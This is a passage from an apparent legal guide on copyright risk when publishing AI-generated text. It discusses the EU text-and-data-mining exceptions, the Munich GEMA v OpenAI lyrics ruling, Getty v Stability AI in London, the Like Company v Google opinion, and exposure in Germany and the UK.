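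3. Take the text down or replace it. Unless the company has a serious fair use argument, removing the passage costs little and cuts off the case for wilfulness. A person should write the new version from the facts. Asking the same chatbot to reword the passage risks producing a close paraphrase.
4. Notify the vendor and the insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic both require prompt notice. Anthropic can refuse to pay if a delay seriously harms the defence. Many media policies cover only claims that the customer reports during the policy period.

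The company should start the fourth step before it finishes the second. It can send the vendor and the insurer a short notice with the complaint attached on the first day, while staff are still comparing the texts. Until both reply, the company should not admit fault or agree to pay, because either may refuse to reimburse a settlement that it did not approve. If the newspaper has already filed suit in federal court, the company generally has 21 days to answer after the papers are formally delivered.

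## Answering the same questions under German, EU and UK law

Suppose people in Munich and London also read the company's flood article, and the newspaper sues there. German, EU and UK law have no general fair use defence. Their statutes list separate exceptions, such as quotation and parody, and a defendant whose copying fits none of them loses, even if the copying was reasonable. Most German exceptions implement EU directives. The UK kept many of the EU's older rules when it left the EU, but it never adopted the 2019 copyright directive, which contains the main exception for training AI.

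US judges separate training from outputs by the purpose of each use. In Europe the distinction comes from the wording of the exception, which covers copies made for analysis and so does not cover publishing an output.

### The exceptions for text and data mining

Article 4 of the 2019 directive permits copying for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns or correlations. Companies may rely on it as well as universities. They must have lawful access to the work and may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. The exception does not cover works whose owners have opted out. Article 3 gives research organisations a broader exception, which owners cannot opt out of.

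Germany implements Article 4 in section 44b of its Copyright Act. The UK's exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, covers only non-commercial research. Training a commercial model on unlicensed text is therefore much harder to defend in the UK.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, discussed the limits of Article 4 in an opinion of November 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks developers may not take works from obvious pirate sites or circumvent technical barriers. Owners must opt out in a machine-readable form. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to leave alone. Even a sentence in a website's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. On this view, the exception shrinks as crawlers improve, because a sentence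 that no crawler could interpret a few years ago may now be a valid opt-out.

### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

GEMA licenses music in Germany on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers. It sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, on 13 November 2024, according to CMS's *Germany* (2026). The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* names two of them, Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Rolf Zuckowski's "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". When asked simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, ChatGPT returned lyrics that largely matched the originals.

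The Munich Regional Court I ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It reasoned as follows about the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o:

1. The lyrics were in the training data, and the outputs matched them.
2. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the models had memorized them.
3. The EU's 2001 copyright directive, which German law follows, covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". A copy counts even if people need a machine to perceive it.
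4. It therefore made no difference that the models held the lyrics as probabilities spread over many weights. The models contained copies.

OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining in section 44b. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling a dataset, because those copies only prepare for the analysis. But a model that can reproduce a whole lyric has kept more than information about it. The court held that the exception covered neither the memorized lyrics nor the outputs, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports.

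The outputs were a separate infringement because they reproduced the lyrics and made them available to the public. OpenAI argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the outputs, but the Munich court held OpenAI responsible. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and put them into service, while the users had asked short questions that contained none of the lyrics, so OpenAI's models had determined the wording. That reasoning would apply less well if a user had pasted the lyrics into the prompt. In California, Anthropic is making a similar argument about users under the American rules on who makes a copy.

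The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and to disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and left the amount of damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. The court recognised that a developer cannot easily remove a text from a trained model but still expected OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a provider might need output filters, licences or retraining to comply. GEMA lost on personality rights because the court did not consider ChatGPT's changes to some of the lyrics a serious violation, according to the law firm MME (2026).

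OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, which does not appear to have ruled.

The ruling is easiest to defend on its own facts. Anyone could get the lyrics by asking for them, so the judges did not have to decide whether a model contains a text that it outputs only once in 1,000 attempts, a question on which American scholars disagree. Models are also much more likely to memorize famous lyrics than ordinary prose, so the case is weak evidence that GPT-4o contained any particular newspaper report.

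### The London ruling on an image generator

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty licenses photographs, and it accused Stability of copying millions of them to train Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions.

Getty dropped most of its copyright case before the trial ended. It dropped the claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in the UK, and UK copyright covers only acts done there. It dropped the claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures.

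The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. Under UK law, this means importing, distributing or otherwise dealing in infringing copies, which somebody else may have made, while knowing or having reason to believe that they infringe. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because training it in the UK would have required copying Getty's photographs.

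The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object, so a downloadable model can be one. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy because, although training on the photographs had changed its weights, the weights had never stored the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over some early outputs that carried imitations of its watermarks.

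Getty's theory was much broader than GEMA's. If it had succeeded, a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could have been an infringing copy in the UK even if it had memorized none of them. American courts have rejected a similar claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data.

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal does not seem to have ruled by late August 2026. Lemley and Cooper last checked some of their sources then, and they cite only the High Court's decision.

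### Why the two courts disagreed

Lemley and Cooper write that the London court "found the opposite" of the Munich court. The results were opposite, but differences in the evidence explain much of that. GEMA could show the Munich court lyrics that ChatGPT had produced. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* points out that Getty apparently could not show that Stable Diffusion had produced clearly memorized pictures. Getty's remaining claim did not depend on the weights storing any pictures, so Smith did not need to decide what would follow if a model did store a protected work.

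The type of model probably mattered less, since Stable Diffusion has also memorized some pictures. But copying is easier to prove for a lyric, because a court can compare the lyric with the output word by word, whereas two photographs of the same footballer may look alike without any copying.

The statutes define copying in similar terms. The UK Act covers reproducing a text "in any material form", including storing it electronically, so an English judge could find a copy of "Atemlos" in GPT-4o on GEMA's evidence. The main legal difference was that GEMA sued directly over reproduction, while Getty had to rely on the rule about imported articles because it had no evidence of training in the UK.

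Developers can therefore draw only limited reassurance from *Getty*, because Smith's reason for clearing the model would not apply to any photograph that Stable Diffusion was found to reproduce reliably.

### Chatbot answers built from press articles

The Munich and London courts considered what a model keeps from its training. *Like Company v. Google*, now before the Court of Justice, mainly concerns articles that a chatbot fetches from the web while answering.

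Like Company runs advertising-funded websites in Hungary. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini mentioned critics of the plan and described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

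Like Company relies on Article 15 of the 2019 directive rather than claiming copyright in its articles. Article 15 gives press publishers established in the EU a separate right over the use of their publications by online services. The court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. Two concern whether training a model on press articles infringes the publisher's right, and whether the exception for text and data mining permits it. The other two concern whether a chatbot's answers reproduce the articles or make them available to the public.

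The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious. The Court heard the case on 10 March 2026. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, the law academic Guadamuz (2026) called Szpunar's line of questioning at the hearing "particularly problematic" and asked whether it meant the usual separation of training from outputs was about to end. However, Szpunar kept the two separate in the opinion he delivered on 3 November.

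Advocate General Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). There is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication. He adds, for completeness, that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. He cautions that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

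On the chatbot's answers, Szpunar begins from the rule that the publisher's right protects the way an article is written and not the facts it reports. Whether a chatbot infringes the right of reproduction then depends on two things:

- How it reached the article. A chatbot that gets round a paywall, or a technical block on scraping, has obtained the article unlawfully.
- What it tells the user. An answer may repeat the facts. It goes too far if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs to open the original.

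Rijo and Cornelißen both read these as alternatives, so either is enough for infringement. The opinion's structure supports this reading, because Szpunar considers the technical copies made during retrieval separately from the answer. If an article's expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers to questions about it, those answers generally also infringe the right to make the article available to the public.

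A provider is responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. This gives providers a reason to install good filters. By contrast, the music publishers suing Anthropic argue that filters show the provider controls the outputs.

Szpunar rejects Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online for free has implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them. He took a consistent position on 19 November in a Belgian case about payments to publishers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026). In the Belgian case, he wrote that when an online service reuses an article already on the publisher's website, it performs a separate act over which the publisher has an exclusive right.

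Paraphrasing an article does not automatically protect the provider, but Like Company may still lose because, as Rijo reports, its dolphin example does not appear to meet Szpunar's test. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) is therefore only partly right about the opinion, under which Google would win on training and probably on the one answer in evidence.

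The test is hard to apply to a 5,000-word feature, because a summary in new words may satisfy a reader who wanted only the main finding. Szpunar's insistence on recognisable expression should protect that summary, and without this condition publishers would come close to having exclusive rights over the facts they report.

His opinion does not bind the Court. The judges have begun deliberating, and Cornelißen reported in early November that they had set no date for a judgment. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges had expected this case to clarify the law. But if the Court agrees that the training questions are hypothetical, it may not rule on whether a model's weights contain copies. The Munich appeals court may then have to answer that question itself or refer it to the Court in Luxembourg.

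### Publishing the 220 words in several countries

The company should assume that the law of each country governs what it publishes to readers there. An American fair use defence does not excuse publication in Germany or the UK. Whether a court there will hear the case depends partly on the audience. The newspaper could sue much more easily if the company published a German-language edition or priced subscriptions in pounds than if a few people in Munich had merely opened its website.

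The newspaper would not need to register its article in either country, and international treaties protect American works in both. A newspaper that registered too late for statutory damages in the US can therefore still bring an ordinary copyright claim in Europe over publication there.

The 140 words the reporter wrote are easily enough for such a claim. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish case about a company that monitored newspapers, the Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract can infringe if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. In 2011 the English Court of Appeal followed that approach in a case against Meltwater, another monitoring service. Eleven words are not a threshold, and neither Europe nor the US has a word count below which copying is always safe.

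The company would then need an exception, and it has no good one:

| | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Closest exception | Quotation, if the article discusses the passage and names its source | Fair dealing for quotation or news reporting, with acknowledgement and no more text than necessary |
| Order to stop | Available even if the company was not at fault | At the judge's discretion, but usual after a finding of infringement |
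| Damages | Only if the company was at least negligent; often the unpaid licence fee | Usually the unpaid licence fee or the newspaper's loss; more if the infringement was flagrant |
| Legal costs | The loser pays, on a statutory scale | The loser usually pays much of them |

A passage that the company didn't know it was copying cannot qualify as a quotation. In *Pelham* (2019), the Court of Justice held that someone who quotes a work must intend to enter into a dialogue with it, and that readers must be able to recognise the quoted work. The UK fair dealing defence fails because the company did not acknowledge the newspaper. A critical review that quotes the sentence about the footbridge and names its source has a good defence in all three countries.

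The Munich ruling against OpenAI does not free a company that publishes AI output from liability, because publishing the output is a separate act. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, GEMA wants licence fees for training, for outputs, and for users making outputs available to the public.

A newspaper established in the EU may also be able to use the press publishers' right if the company's website counts as an online service. The right lasts about two years from publication and does not cover very short extracts. An American newspaper does not have it, and the UK has no equivalent. Copyright is usually the simpler claim for copied sentences because the newspaper does not have to show that readers could do without the original.

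A company that runs an open model on its own servers in Germany faces a further risk. Under the Munich court's reasoning, installing a model on a server also copies any lyrics the model has memorized. The High Court's ruling makes that claim harder to bring in the UK, at least where the copyright owner cannot show that the model stores the work.

For most publishers, separate editorial rules for each country would cost more than they save. They can instead apply the strictest rule everywhere by licensing a copied passage, quoting it with a reason and a credit, or rewriting the piece from the facts. If a German copyright owner complains, deleting the article does not normally end the dispute, because German courts presume that an infringer may repeat the infringement until it signs an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repeat. The undertaking can bind a publisher for years, so the publisher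 should check the archive, the app and any syndicated copies before signing.
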